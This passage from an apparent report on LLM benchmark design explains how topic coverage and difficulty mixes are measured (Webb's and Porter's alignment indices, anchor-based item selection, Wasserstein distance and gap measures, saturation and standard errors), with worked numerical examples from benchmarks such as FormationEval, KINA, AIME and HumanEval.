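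Published tables count in different ways, sometimes within one paper. Han and colleagues count labels for sub-fields but split questions when they chart the kinds of evidence, such as spectra and microscope images. FormationEval reports shares of questions, which add up to 136%. In Florida, an item counted once for every objective a reviewer assigned to it, and items worth several points counted more than once, so the 50 items produced about 70 matches per reviewer. A topic table should therefore state what it counts and whether its percentages should add up to 100.

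### How the source material sets the mix

FormationEval shows how a benchmark can meet its overall difficulty target but have very few hard questions on some topics. GPT-5.2, a language model, wrote 262 of the questions from a general textbook on petroleum geoscience, 219 from a textbook on well logging, and the other 24 from a Dutch university's open course materials. Well logging means measuring the rock around a well, usually by lowering instruments into the well. It is central to petrophysics, the study of the physical properties of rocks and the fluids in them.

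The model worked through the sources roughly a chapter at a time and wrote 5 to 12 questions for each chapter, so a topic's share of the benchmark depended largely on how many chapters covered it. One of the three sources was a textbook on well logging, and as a result 54% of the questions involved petrophysics.

| Domain | Easy | Medium | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrophysics | 49 | 159 | 64 | 272 |
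| Petroleum geology | 50 | 70 | 31 | 151 |
| Sedimentology | 30 | 54 | 14 | 98 |
| Geophysics | 19 | 44 | 17 | 80 |
| Reservoir engineering | 13 | 25 | 5 | 43 |
| Drilling engineering | 10 | 11 | 3 | 24 |
| Production engineering | 5 | 8 | 1 | 14 |
| All questions | 132 | 274 | 99 | 505 |

The columns add up to more than the bottom row because a question can belong to several domains.

The target for *FormationEval* was 30% easy, 50% medium and 20% hard questions, and the final benchmark has 26%, 54% and 20%. Relabelling or replacing about 4% of the questions would close the gap. But petrophysics accounts for 64 of the 99 hard questions, while production engineering has one and drilling three. *FormationEval* attributes the shortage to the sources' limited coverage of these topics. A blueprint with a target for each combination of domain and level would have shown where another source was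 needed.

The right mix of topics depends on what the benchmark is for, and a company that interprets well logs might want even more petrophysics. Reservoir engineering makes up a third of the items in *PetroBench*, compared with 9% of the questions in FormationEval. A model that does well on one could therefore do noticeably worse on the other, and neither score measures general knowledge of petroleum.

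### Comparing one model's scores across topics

A model's scores by topic can reflect the mix of question difficulty as well as the model's strengths and weaknesses. FormationEval identifies petrophysics as the most challenging domain for the models. But petrophysics also has the smallest share of easy questions (18%) and the largest share of hard ones (24%), so part of its apparent difficulty could come from that mix.

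A model that answered 95% of easy questions, 80% of medium ones and 65% of hard ones correctly in every domain would score 79% in petrophysics and 84% in drilling engineering on FormationEval. It would look weaker in petrophysics, even though it is equally good at both, because the two domains have different mixes of difficulty. In practice the effect could be larger, smaller or reversed, since FormationEval's medium questions were harder for models than its hard ones.

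In *QuantumBench*, Minami and colleagues consider it meaningless to compare one model's scores across categories, because difficulty and expertise vary between fields and types of problem. They recommend comparing different models within each category, which is fair because all the models answer the same questions.

The type of problem varies between sub-disciplines at least as much as the difficulty does. Of the 86 questions on quantum chemistry, 64 require a numerical calculation, compared with one of the 107 on quantum field theory. A model that makes arithmetic mistakes would score worse in quantum chemistry even if it understood both fields equally well.

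Designers can reduce the problem by giving every topic the same mix of levels and problem types, or by comparing topics within each level and then averaging, as with question formats. Both methods require the labels to mean the same thing in every topic, which is doubtful for *OmniMatBench*.

The same caution applies to SEE. Across 28 models, accuracy averaged 41.6% in organic chemistry and 27.8% in organic and polymer materials. Models may well know less about polymers, but the experts who wrote those questions may also have made them harder. Han and colleagues add that results for sub-fields with few questions need careful interpretation.

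### Webb's four criteria

Once the items have topics, a designer needs some way to judge whether the coverage is good enough. The method that US states have used most was developed by Norman Webb, whose depth-of-knowledge levels form part of it. It compares a test with a curriculum that has broad areas, each divided into specific objectives. An objective is "hit" when a reviewer assigns an item to it. Webb judges each area by four criteria:

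- Categorical concurrence requires at least six items on the area, a minimum meant to make a separate score for it reasonably reliable.
- Depth-of-knowledge consistency requires at least half of the items to demand as much thinking as their objectives do, or more.
- Range of knowledge requires at least half of the area's objectives to have one or more items.
- Balance of representation requires a score of at least 0.7 on an index of how evenly the hits are spread.

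A narrow miss counts as "weakly" meeting the criterion, for example if 40 to 50% of the objectives have an item or the balance index is between 0.6 and 0.7. The thresholds are judgments. Webb chose 50% for the range of knowledge, assuming that a test should cover more than half of an area, and notes that a state could ask for more. The depth criterion sets only a lower limit, so, as Forte points out, a test could pass it with many items more complex than anything in the curriculum.

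The balance index is calculated as follows. Let O be the number of objectives with at least one hit, I_k the number of hits on objective k, and H the total number of hits in the area. Then

Balance = 1 − (Σ |1/O − I_k/H|) / 2

1/O is the share of hits each objective would have if the hits were spread evenly, and I_k/H is the share it actually has. Dividing by two avoids counting each misplaced hit twice, once as an excess on one objective and once as a shortfall on another.

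Suppose five objectives have 12, 4, 2, 1 and 1 hits. An even share would be 0.20.

| Objective | Hits | Actual share | Difference from 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| B | 4 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| C | 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| D | 1 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| E | 1 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Total | 20 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Half of 0.80 is 0.40, so the index is 0.6, at the bottom of the "weak" range. The 0.40 means that eight of the 20 hits, or 40%, would have to move from objective A to C, D and E to make the distribution even.

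If each of the five objectives had four hits, the index would be a perfect 1.0. It would still be 1.0 if the area had five more objectives with no items, because O counts only the objectives that were hit. The area would also meet the range criterion, since exactly half of its objectives have an item, and 20 items are more than enough for categorical concurrence. A test could therefore omit half of an area's objectives and still pass all three criteria that concern topics.

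The Florida test comes close to this. In the area of number sense, concepts and operations, reviewers found items for an average of 6.67 of the 11 objectives, or 61%. The balance index averaged 0.71, so the area passed. If the index had compared the hits with equal shares for all 11 objectives, it could not have averaged more than 0.61, because each objective without items would have lowered the maximum by one-eleventh. In Wisconsin's Grade 3 reading test, only three items measured the area "evaluate and extend text". Reviewers found no items on making predictions or on extending themes to other situations, yet the area passed on balance.

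Webb intended the balance index to be read alongside the range criterion, which checks for missing objectives. In Wisconsin, the area with three items failed on categorical concurrence and was weak on range, so the full set of criteria did reveal the problem. Benchmark designers might borrow the balance index alone, because its name suggests a complete check, and miss such problems.

### Comparing the benchmark with a target

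Webb's index also treats equal shares for all topics as ideal, even when the curriculum emphasizes some topics for good reasons. Forte suggests first checking that the blueprint is reasonable, then comparing each topic's share of the score points with its share in the blueprint.

An index by Andrew Porter does something similar, with the curriculum as the target. It is part of the Surveys of Enacted Curriculum, a project that also asks teachers what they actually teach. Reviewers place both the test items and the curriculum objectives in a grid of topics and kinds of thinking. They can assign an item to as many as three cells, and its points are split equally between them, so a two-point item in three cells adds two-thirds of a point to each. If x_k is cell k's share of the test and y_k its share of the curriculum, the index is

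Alignment = 1 − (Σ |x_k − y_k|) / 2

This equals one minus the measure of imbalance introduced at the start, which is the fraction of items that would have to move to meet the target. It can also be calculated for topics alone, ignoring the kinds of thinking.

In the earlier example with ten topics, each topic has a target of 10%, but five have 20% of the items each and five have none. Every topic differs from its target by 0.10, so the differences add up to 1.0 and the index is 0.5, compared with a perfect 1.0 on Webb's index. Half of the items would have to move to the missing topics to meet the targets.

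Porter's index can be high even when topics are missing, if those topics have small targets. Suppose the five missing topics each make up only 2% of the curriculum, and the other five 18% each. The index is then 0.9. That may describe the overall match fairly, but a topic can matter more than its share suggests, as rare diseases do in medicine, so designers should list the empty topics next to the index.

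The index also depends on how finely the topics are divided. Suppose someone merges the ten equal topics into five pairs, each containing one covered topic and one missing one. Every pair then has 20% of the items and a target of 20%, so the index rises from 0.5 to 1.0 although the test has not changed. Merging topics can never lower the index, so a designer can use broad categories to get a better result. Values from benchmarks with different topic lists are therefore not comparable.

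The target also needs justification. Porter's method gives each curriculum objective the same weight, so a topic that the curriculum's writers divided into ten objectives counts for more than one they summed up in three. The number of objectives may partly reflect the writers' style rather than the emphasis they intended.

Some educational testers doubt that such numbers can settle the question. Achieve, a US education organisation, has reviewers discuss how well a test matches a curriculum, and Forte reports its statement that "there is no mathematical formula for matching a test to standards." An index is still useful for comparing successive drafts of a benchmark against the same list and target, but someone who knows the subject has to decide whether an omission matters.

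### Choosing items to cover a subject

The methods described so far check a finished set of items. Jin and colleagues also tried to build coverage into the selection of items for KINA. For each discipline, experts drew up a short list of "anchors", which were the methods, problems, theorems, concepts and applications they considered central to it. A language model then rated how strongly each candidate item supports each anchor, on a scale from 0 to 1.

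If S is a set of items, μ(u) is the weight of anchor u, and s(q, u) is the rating of item q for that anchor, the coverage of the set is

F(S) = Σ μ(u) × max s(q, u)

For each anchor, the formula takes the maximum over the items in S, and it then sums over the anchors. Only the best item for each anchor counts, so a second item about the same anchor adds little or nothing.

Checking every possible set of items would take far too long. Jin and colleagues instead use a greedy method, which starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the item that raises F the most. Suppose a discipline has three anchors with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and there are four candidates:

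| Item | Anchor 1 | Anchor 2 | Anchor 3 | Coverage alone | Gain after choosing P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.51 | – |
| Q | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| R | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| T | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.21 | 0.18 |

The method picks P first because it has the highest coverage alone. Q has the second-highest, but it mostly supports the anchor that P already covers, so adding it would raise coverage by just 0.02, to 0.53. The method picks R instead, which brings coverage to 0.75.

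Greedy selection does not always find the best set, but it cannot do very badly. Adding an item never lowers F, and an item adds less as the set grows. For functions with these two properties, a well-known theorem guarantees that greedy selection of a fixed number of items reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest possible value. (The selection for KINA also has quotas for each subfield and a rule against near-duplicates. With quotas in general, the standard guarantee for greedy selection is lower, at 50%.)

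The guarantee applies to F, which, as Jin and colleagues acknowledge, is only a proxy for how well the items represent the discipline. If the experts forget an important concept, it has no anchor, and leaving it out does not lower F. If the language model overrates how strongly an item supports an anchor, the formula treats the anchor as covered. And if no candidate item deals with an anchor, even the best possible set will miss it, so a guarantee of 63% of the optimum does not ensure good coverage.

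KINA's difficulty filter could work against its coverage objective. An item was eligible only if at least three of five leading models answered it incorrectly. Textbooks explain a discipline's central ideas most often, so models are likely to answer questions about them correctly. Items about these ideas may have been more likely to fail the filter, or may have needed an obscure twist to pass it. Publishing each anchor's coverage before and after filtering would show how much was lost.

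The anchors are still better than a plain count of topics, which would show a subfield as covered even if all its items dealt with side issues. An expert's list of central ideas gives designers a stricter check, and other experts can object to what it leaves out. However, KINA's 261 subfields average only 3.4 items each, so the benchmark includes many subfields without testing any of them in depth.

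### Does a better match predict better results?

Traynor used data from 11 US states to test whether coverage indices predict how students do on tests. One might expect them to if they measure something real. Schools are supposed to teach the curriculum, so students should find a test easier when its content matches what their state's curriculum emphasises.

The test items came from two large 2007 studies of school mathematics, the US National Assessment of Educational Progress and the international TIMSS. Students in different states answered the same items, but an item could match the curriculum well in one state and poorly in another. Traynor measured this match with a method based on the Surveys of Enacted Curriculum and tested whether it was related to the proportion of students in each state who answered the item correctly, after allowing for other characteristics of the states and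 items.

In Grade 8, Traynor found no statistically or practically significant relationship between the alignment measure and item difficulty, regardless of how strongly the curriculum emphasised an item's type of content. The Grade 4 data weakly supported part of the method, because the share of objectives on a topic was related as expected to other measures of the state's emphasis on it.

Topic coverage still matters despite the Grade 8 result, because it affects what a score means, which is separate from how high the score is. A test could match a syllabus perfectly and still be very hard, or be easy but cover the wrong subject. The prediction also depends on how closely teachers follow the written curriculum and whether students learned the material in an earlier grade. The topic categories were coarse, so an item and an objective could share a category without having much in common.

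But the result weakens the case for treating an alignment index as a validated measurement. Traynor found little outside evidence that such numbers measure how well a test represents its subject, even though a value of 0.8 may look like an established indicator of quality. For language models, the expected relationship is even less clear, because nobody trains a model by teaching it the syllabus behind a benchmark, and a minor topic in the syllabus could make up much of the training data.

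Traynor suggests that researchers look for other evidence, such as whether independent panels of qualified experts, trained by different people, reach the same results. Benchmark designers could check this with fairly little work by having a second group of experts relabel a sample of items and publishing both groups' counts, including the topics for which each group found no items.

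## How the spread of difficulty changes which model scores higher

As the two-level example at the start showed, the mix of basic and advanced items can decide which of two models scores higher. An example with three levels makes it clearer when this happens. Suppose model A answers 95% of easy items correctly, 70% of medium ones and 20% of hard ones, while model B answers 85%, 70% and 40%. Their overall scores depend on the mix:

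| Easy / medium / hard items | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% / 30% / 10% | 80% | 76% |
| 20% / 30% / 50% | 50% | 58% |

The medium items don't affect which model leads, because both models score 70% on them. A scores 10 points higher on easy items and 20 points lower on hard ones, so A leads only if the benchmark has more than twice as many easy items as hard ones. With equal numbers at each level, B would lead by about three points.

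Changing the mix of difficulty levels can reverse the ranking of two models only if each model is more accurate than the other at some level. When designers publish accuracy at each level, readers can check whether a ranking depends on the mix.

Something similar may have happened on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems written by mathematicians. The benchmark has 295 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 43 harder ones in Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The essay *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* gives rough figures for two of Google's Gemini 3 models. The first solved about 40% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 and 20% in Tier 4, and the second solved about 60% and 5%. With the tiers weighted by their current sizes, the second model would lead by about 16 percentage points. The first would lead only if Tier 4 made up more than 57% of the problems. These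 figures are only an illustration, because they predate June 2026, when Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

### A benchmark as a distribution over difficulty

In October 2026, Sun and colleagues, whose 12-model difficulty estimates were discussed earlier, published a general theory of these reversals. They assign each item a difficulty z from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest). If s(z) is a model's expected accuracy on items of difficulty z, the model's benchmark score is the average of s(z) over all the items. This is the weighted average described at the start, with difficulty values instead of cells. A designer can compare the distribution of the items' difficulties with a target distribution.

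The comparison uses the Wasserstein distance, W, which is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, where movement is the share of items moved times the distance they move. If easy, medium and hard items are placed at 0, 0.5 and 1, changing the opening example's 60/30/10 mix into 20/30/50 means moving 40% of the items from 0 to 1, so W is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. Moving the same 40% only from easy to medium would give 0.2. The earlier measure of imbalance would be 0.4 in both cases, because it ignores how far apart the levels are.

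Now let Δ(z) be B's accuracy minus A's at difficulty z, and let L be the steepest rate at which Δ changes along the scale. Sun and colleagues prove that

|D_benchmark − D_target| ≤ L × W

where D is B's overall score minus A's under each distribution. In the example, Δ is −0.10 on easy items, 0 on medium ones and 0.20 on hard ones. It rises by 0.10 over the first half of the scale, a rate of 0.2, and by 0.20 over the second half, a rate of 0.4. L is therefore 0.4, and the bound is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The actual distortion is 0.12, since B trails by 0.04 on the benchmark but leads by 0.08 under the target. It is smaller than the bound because the bound applies the steepest rate to the whole scale.

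A model that leads by more than L × W on the benchmark would therefore still lead under the target. A leads by four points, well short of the 16 it would need.

The bound has limited use as a practical test. L differs for every pair of models, and estimating it requires their accuracy at each difficulty. An analyst who has those figures can calculate the target scores directly. The theorem is more helpful for explaining when the mix matters. If one model leads by about the same margin at every difficulty, L is close to zero and any mix will give nearly the same margin. If each model leads at different difficulties, even a modest mismatch can change which one scores higher.

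### Choosing a target

When designers know nothing about how people will use the scores, Sun and colleagues recommend a uniform target, with items spread evenly from easiest to hardest, because it protects against the worst case. Suppose a new model beats an old one by 30 points at one of three difficulty levels and ties at the other two, but nobody knows which. With equal numbers of items at each level, the new model leads by 10 points overall wherever the improvement lies. With a 60/30/10 mix, it leads by 18, 9 or 3 points, depending on the level. Any uneven mix has a level with less than a third of the items, so the lead in its worst case is below 10 points.

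In the formal version of the argument, the average difference between two models across the difficulty scale is fixed, but the difference can occur anywhere on the scale. Only a uniform distribution of difficulty guarantees that the measured difference will be at least as large as that average.

However, an average across the difficulty scale gives equal weight to each part of the scale, so the conclusion depends on the units of difficulty. For example, items with difficulties of −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 in item response theory are evenly spaced on that scale. But a model with an ability of 0 would fail them 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98% of the time, so on a scale of failure rates they would be bunched at both ends.

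Sun and colleagues present the uniform target only as a default, and designers usually know something about the intended use. A company that wants a model to answer technicians' questions could estimate the difficulty of a sample of past questions, using the same method as for the benchmark, and take that distribution as its target. Most of those questions might be easy. A research group that already has a good model for routine work might care only about the hardest fifth of the scale.

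A scoring rule can also contain an unstated target. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes a rule that weights each item by one divided by its success rate, so an item solved in 10% of attempts counts nine times as much as one solved in 90%. Applied to the 60/30/10 mix in the opening example, this rule turns A's four-point lead into an exact tie at 70%. If a third model that scored 90%, 70% and 0% joined the comparison, the success rate on hard items would fall, their weight would rise, and B would lead by two points, even though A's and B's answers would be the same.

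In *EIP*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried a more elaborate rule on 30 models and 35,550 questions from six benchmarks. A model gets more credit for solving hard questions, and a question counts as harder if competent models fail it. The software updates the model scores and the question difficulties in turn until both settle. The ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.85 with the ranking by plain accuracy, which means about 33 of the 435 pairs of models changed order. For example, GPT-4o had higher accuracy than Gemini 1.5 Pro but ranked below it, because Gemini 1.5 Pro did better on medium and hard questions.

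Another reversal shows a risk of rewarding hard items heavily. Qwen2-0.5B, a very small model, had an accuracy of 20% but ranked above DeepSeek-Chat-Lite, which had 30%. It ranked higher because it answered 5.5% of the hard questions correctly, while DeepSeek-Chat-Lite answered 2.4%. Both rates are so low that lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions could explain the difference.

### Gaps along the scale

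A benchmark can be close to its target overall and still have no items in some range of difficulty. Sun and colleagues measure this with the largest gap, G, the greatest distance between two neighbouring items on the difficulty scale. If six items have difficulties of 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.7, 0.9 and 1, the largest gap is 0.4, between the third and fourth items.

Gaps matter most to developers who run a benchmark repeatedly during training to see whether a model is improving. Suppose the model improves only within a band of difficulty of width w. If w is no larger than G, the whole band could fall inside the gap. Sun and colleagues prove that, in that worst case, no statistical test can detect the improvement more often than it raises false alarms, however many times the developers rerun the benchmark. If w is larger than G, at least one item must fall inside the band, and enough reruns will reveal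 the improvement.

In practice, improvements are seldom confined to a narrow range of difficulty. A model that gets better at items of difficulty 0.5 will usually get somewhat better at items of difficulty 0.3 and 0.7 too, and its scores on those items would reflect this. The theorem is also too lenient, because it assumes that a single item can represent all items of the same difficulty. Rerunning that item a thousand times gives a precise estimate for one question on one topic, but that question may not be typical.

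Three-level difficulty labels cannot reveal these gaps, because every benchmark with easy, medium and hard items would have a largest gap of 0.5, however difficult the items actually were.

### Results for 25 benchmarks

Sun and colleagues applied both measures to 25 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, science, medicine, logic, instruction-following and multi-step computer tasks. For 21 benchmarks, they used the same 12 models as before, with at least four attempts per item. For the other four, which test computer tasks, they used published results from 15 to 66 models, with one attempt per item. They estimated difficulty with a one-parameter item response model, adding a guessing term for multiple choice, and rescaled each benchmark from 0 for its easiest item to 1 for its hardest. They then measured how far the item difficulties were from an evenly spaced set of the same size.

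Ten of the 25 benchmarks had a distance of at least 0.10, which means their items would have to move by an average of 10% of the scale or more. Eight had a gap of at least 0.10. The table gives a selection. Its last column, added for this report, shows the largest gap expected if n items fell at random along the scale, which is (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)) / (n − 1).

| Benchmark | Items | Distance from even spread | Largest gap | Gap expected by chance |
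|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA (science) | 4,241 | 0.178 | 0.045 | 0.002 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 500 | 0.164 | 0.058 | 0.014 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 164 | 0.148 | 0.165 | 0.035 |
| BBH five-object puzzles (logic) | 250 | 0.099 | 0.128 | 0.024 |
| AMC23 (mathematics) | 40 | 0.089 | 0.217 | 0.109 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 198 | 0.080 | 0.066 | 0.030 |
| AIME24 (mathematics) | 30 | 0.077 | 0.179 | 0.137 |
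| AIME26 (mathematics) | 30 | 0.085 | 0.119 | 0.137 |
| CORE-Bench Hard (computer tasks) | 45 | 0.036 | 0.113 | 0.099 |

The two measures detect different problems. ScienceQA has the greatest distance of all 25 benchmarks but only small gaps, because its thousands of items fill the scale, but unevenly. CORE-Bench Hard has the smallest distance but a gap of 0.113. HumanEval does poorly on both measures.

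The smallest benchmarks have gaps mostly because they have few items. AIME26, a set of 30 competition problems, has a slightly smaller gap than 30 problems of random difficulty usually would. The gaps in HumanEval and the logic puzzles are about five times as large as chance would produce, so certain difficulties are missing from their items. A gap limits what a benchmark can detect whatever its cause, as Sun and colleagues point out, but the remedy depends on the cause. AIME26 needs more problems of almost any difficulty, while HumanEval needs problems whose difficulty falls in its gap.

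The counts of ten and eight are uncertain because errors in the difficulty estimates could move some benchmarks across the thresholds. These errors give a standard deviation of about 0.01 for the distance and 0.02 to 0.04 for the largest gap. The logic puzzles missed the threshold for distance by 0.001, and CORE-Bench Hard passed the threshold for gaps by 0.013. A benchmark with too many easy items can also have the same distance as one with too many hard items, so designers should publish a chart of the difficulties alongside the distance.

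### What the rescaling hides

Rescaling the item difficulties in every benchmark to run from 0 to 1 removes information about how widely they range. Suppose one benchmark has items spread evenly between difficulties of −3 and 3 in item response theory, and another has them spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both would be almost perfectly uniform after rescaling. But a model with an ability of 0 would have success rates from 95% down to 5% on the first benchmark, and only from 50% down to 27% on the second.

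The rescaling also makes it impossible to find a gap at either end. The hardest item is always at 1, so a benchmark of primary school arithmetic could show no gaps even though none of its items are hard enough to test a strong model. Designers can avoid this by publishing the difficulties before rescaling, along with the estimated abilities of the models they want to compare. To compare two benchmarks, they would also need to estimate all the difficulties together on one scale.

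One unusual item can greatly change how evenly the difficulties appear to be spread. After rescaling, ten items with evenly spaced difficulties from 0 to 9 have a distance from an even spread of 0.03 and a largest gap of 0.11. If the hardest item had a difficulty of 18 instead of 9, the other nine would be squeezed into the lower half of the scale, the distance would rise to 0.21 and the largest gap to 0.56. Because a wrong reference answer can produce such an item, designers should inspect the easiest and hardest items before rescaling.

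Difficulty estimates also depend on which models are used. In their EIP study, Zhang and colleagues compared estimates from models of different sizes. Using only large models, they rated 58% of the questions as overly easy. More than 30% were impossible for the small models, and more than 30% for the medium-sized ones. With all sizes together, fewer than 3% of questions were at either extreme. But when Sun and colleagues left out one of their 12 models at a time, the average correlation with the original estimates was still at least 0.97 on each of the 21 benchmarks.

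But the 12 models are all open-weight, and they include old and very small ones such as Vicuna-7B. A benchmark whose difficulty is evenly spread for this group may be mostly easy for the strongest models of late 2026. Removing one model at a time cannot test for that, so someone would have to repeat the analysis with a stronger group.

Some evidence suggests that a more even spread of difficulty brings a benchmark's ranking of models closer to the rankings from other benchmarks. Sun and colleagues removed items from eight mathematics benchmarks to make difficulty more evenly spread in each, then compared each benchmark's ranking of the 12 models with the average of the other seven. The mean rank correlation rose from 0.890 to 0.930, while removing the same number of items at random gave 0.895. About 60% of the gain came from Minerva-Math, whose correlation rose from 0.601 to 0.790, and three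 benchmarks' correlations did not change. The difficulty estimates and the rankings came from the same models, so a test on new models would be more convincing.

### Filling the gaps with rewritten items

To close the gaps, Sun and colleagues built BenchFill, a procedure in which a language model rewrites existing items until one lands in the middle of a gap. Each round has four steps:

1. The software picks the four items whose difficulties are closest to the target.
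2. A language model, MiniMax-M2.7, writes four new versions of each. It sees the target difficulty and up to 16 nearby items with their difficulties.
3. GPT-5.4 checks the reference answers and discards versions that fail.
4. The calibration models answer the remaining versions. The software estimates each version's difficulty, keeping the models' abilities fixed so that the result is on the original scale.

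The new versions then join the pool for the next round. The search stops after eight rounds, or earlier if a version comes within 0.01 of the target. At least three human experts review the final item.

On eight benchmarks, adding three items reduced the combined size of the three largest gaps by 21% to 39%. The average reduction was 33%, close to the 35% that items exactly in the middle of each gap would give. Rewriting the same number of randomly chosen items, without the feedback between rounds, reduced the combined size by 18%.

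The procedure clearly reduces the gaps, but this is useful only if the new item detects progress that the old ones don't. Sun and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning three models to improve around a gap in AIME24, AIME25 or AIME26. On the original 30 problems, no model's gain was statistically significant. With one BenchFill item added, the gains were 2.4, 3.7 and 3.4 points, all significant.

Because the added item is one of 31, those gains mean that accuracy on that single problem rose by about 72, 84 and 100 points. In the last case, the model went from never solving the problem to always solving it, while its average on the other 30 hardly changed. The item detected a change, but a jump that large may mean the model learned to solve one kind of problem, not that it improved generally at that difficulty. Testing several new items of the same difficulty on different topics would help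 show which explanation is right.

Rewriting also tends to repeat the topics a benchmark already has. In one original problem, the solver must find how many white rooks can share an 8 × 8 chessboard with 6 black ones if rooks may attack only the other colour. BenchFill's version uses a 9 × 9 board and 7 black rooks, which raised the estimated difficulty from 0.864 to 0.886. This fills a gap in difficulty but doubles the weight of chessboard problems. Sun and colleagues have released larger versions of AMC23 and the three AIME sets in which 40 to 50% of the items are rewrites, so anyone using them should recount the topics. Designers of an expert-written benchmark could use the same difficulty targets to commission new questions from experts, but this would cost more.

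### How a benchmark stops separating models

A benchmark's items stay the same while models improve, so a mix of difficulties that separated models well at release can later produce nearly identical scores. This table uses the formula from item response theory to show how large the effect can be. Each figure is the difference in score between two models one unit of ability apart.

| Difficulty of the items | Early models (abilities 0 and 1) | Later models (abilities 4 and 5) |
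|---|---|---|
| All at 0.5 | 24.5 points | 1.8 points |
| 60% at −1, 30% at 1, 10% at 3 | 16.6 points | 2.6 points |
| Equal shares at −3, −1, 1, 3 and 5 | 9.9 points | 8.3 points |

Putting all the items at one difficulty separates the early models best, but both later models score at least 97%, which leaves little room to separate them. In the 60/30/10 mix, the hardest tenth of the items accounts for more than half of the remaining difference between the later models. The even spread separates the early models much less, but keeps most of that separation for the later ones. The blog post *A benchmark is a sensor* describes this trade-off, in which varying the difficulty of a fixed number of questions widens the range of ability measured but makes the results noisier.

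The change in separation can also make progress look slower than it is. Both pairs of models in the table are one unit apart, but on the first benchmark the later step would look less than a tenth as large as the earlier one. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* warns against reading trends from charts of benchmark scores because the choice of tasks stretches some parts of the scale and compresses others.

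Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for this loss of separation in 60 language model benchmarks. They compared the gap between the first and fifth best models with the uncertainty in their scores, and found high or very high saturation in 29 benchmarks. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, although the trend with age was not statistically significant on its own. Benchmarks with open questions were no less saturated than those with closed ones. Benchmarks curated by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

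The figure of 29 depends on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated uncertainty. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, they used the square root of the number of items, so a test with 400 items counts as if it had 20. When they used the full number, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category, though the order of the benchmarks changed little. Their results are therefore more reliable for identifying which benchmarks have lost the most separation than for counting how many have lost it.

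Developers of the strongest models have stopped reporting scores on some older tests. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that several leading models score above 90% on MMLU, and that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 published no results for MMLU or MATH-500. These tests may still separate weaker models, even if they are too easy to separate the strongest ones.

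Harder questions can restore the gaps between the top models' scores. On 27 October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, released a new version of its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. The company removed saturated questions from its factual knowledge test and adopted a hard subset of 40 questions from a science benchmark. The best model's lead over the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. The harder questions may have contributed, but Artificial Analysis also added two benchmarks, removed three and changed others, so the increase can't be attributed to difficulty alone.

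Part of such an increase can come from arithmetic alone. If every model answers the same 60% of items correctly, removing those items multiplies every difference between the models' scores by 2.5, so a lead of 4 points becomes 10. The models stay in the same order and are no further apart in ability.

Removing items that are nearly, but not fully, saturated can change which model ranks higher. In the opening example, A and B score 95% and 85% on easy items, and a designer might decide that these items no longer test much. Dropping them from the 60/30/10 mix leaves three medium items for every hard one. A then scores 57.5% and B scores 62.5%, so B leads by five points, whereas A led by four on the original mix. A designer who revises a benchmark like this should score the same models on both versions and publish the two rankings together, so that readers don't mistake a change in the items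 for a change in the models.

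## How many questions each level and topic needs

A benchmark can have many items overall but too few for each combination of difficulty, format and discipline. Three difficulty levels, four question formats and three disciplines make 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 cells, so even 1,200 items average only 33 per cell. Real benchmarks also spread their items unevenly. *PetroBench* has this structure and this many items, but only two are advanced multiple-choice questions, so at least one of the three disciplines has no questions of that kind.

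### The margin of error of one score

If a model answers a share p of n items correctly, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error is roughly how much the score would vary if the designers had drawn a different set of n items of the same kind. A 95% margin of error is 1.96 times as large. With 100 items and 50% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.25/100) = 0.05, so the margin is about plus or minus 10 points. *PetroBench* has 43 advanced short-answer items, which gives a margin of about plus or minus 15 points at the same accuracy. Halving the margin requires four times as many items.

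Two items give almost no information about a model's accuracy. A model that can answer half of all such questions will get both right a quarter of the time, and the formula would then give a standard error of zero. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) ran simulations to find methods that work for 15 to 100 items. For right-or-wrong answers, the best choice was the Wilson interval, which allows for the uncertainty that remains when a model gets everything right. For two correct answers out of two, it runs from 34% to 100%. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. For fewer than 100 items, Arawjo also advises against bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the observed answers, because they were too narrow in nearly every test.

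All these margins assume that the items are a random draw from a much larger, unseen set of possible questions, as Miller (2024) states in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes accuracy on the benchmark's own items from accuracy on the wider set. The latter has wider intervals because it also depends on which items the designers happened to select. Experts do not write questions at random, so they may all omit the same topic. The standard error covers only chance variation in which questions were selected and does not account for such a gap.

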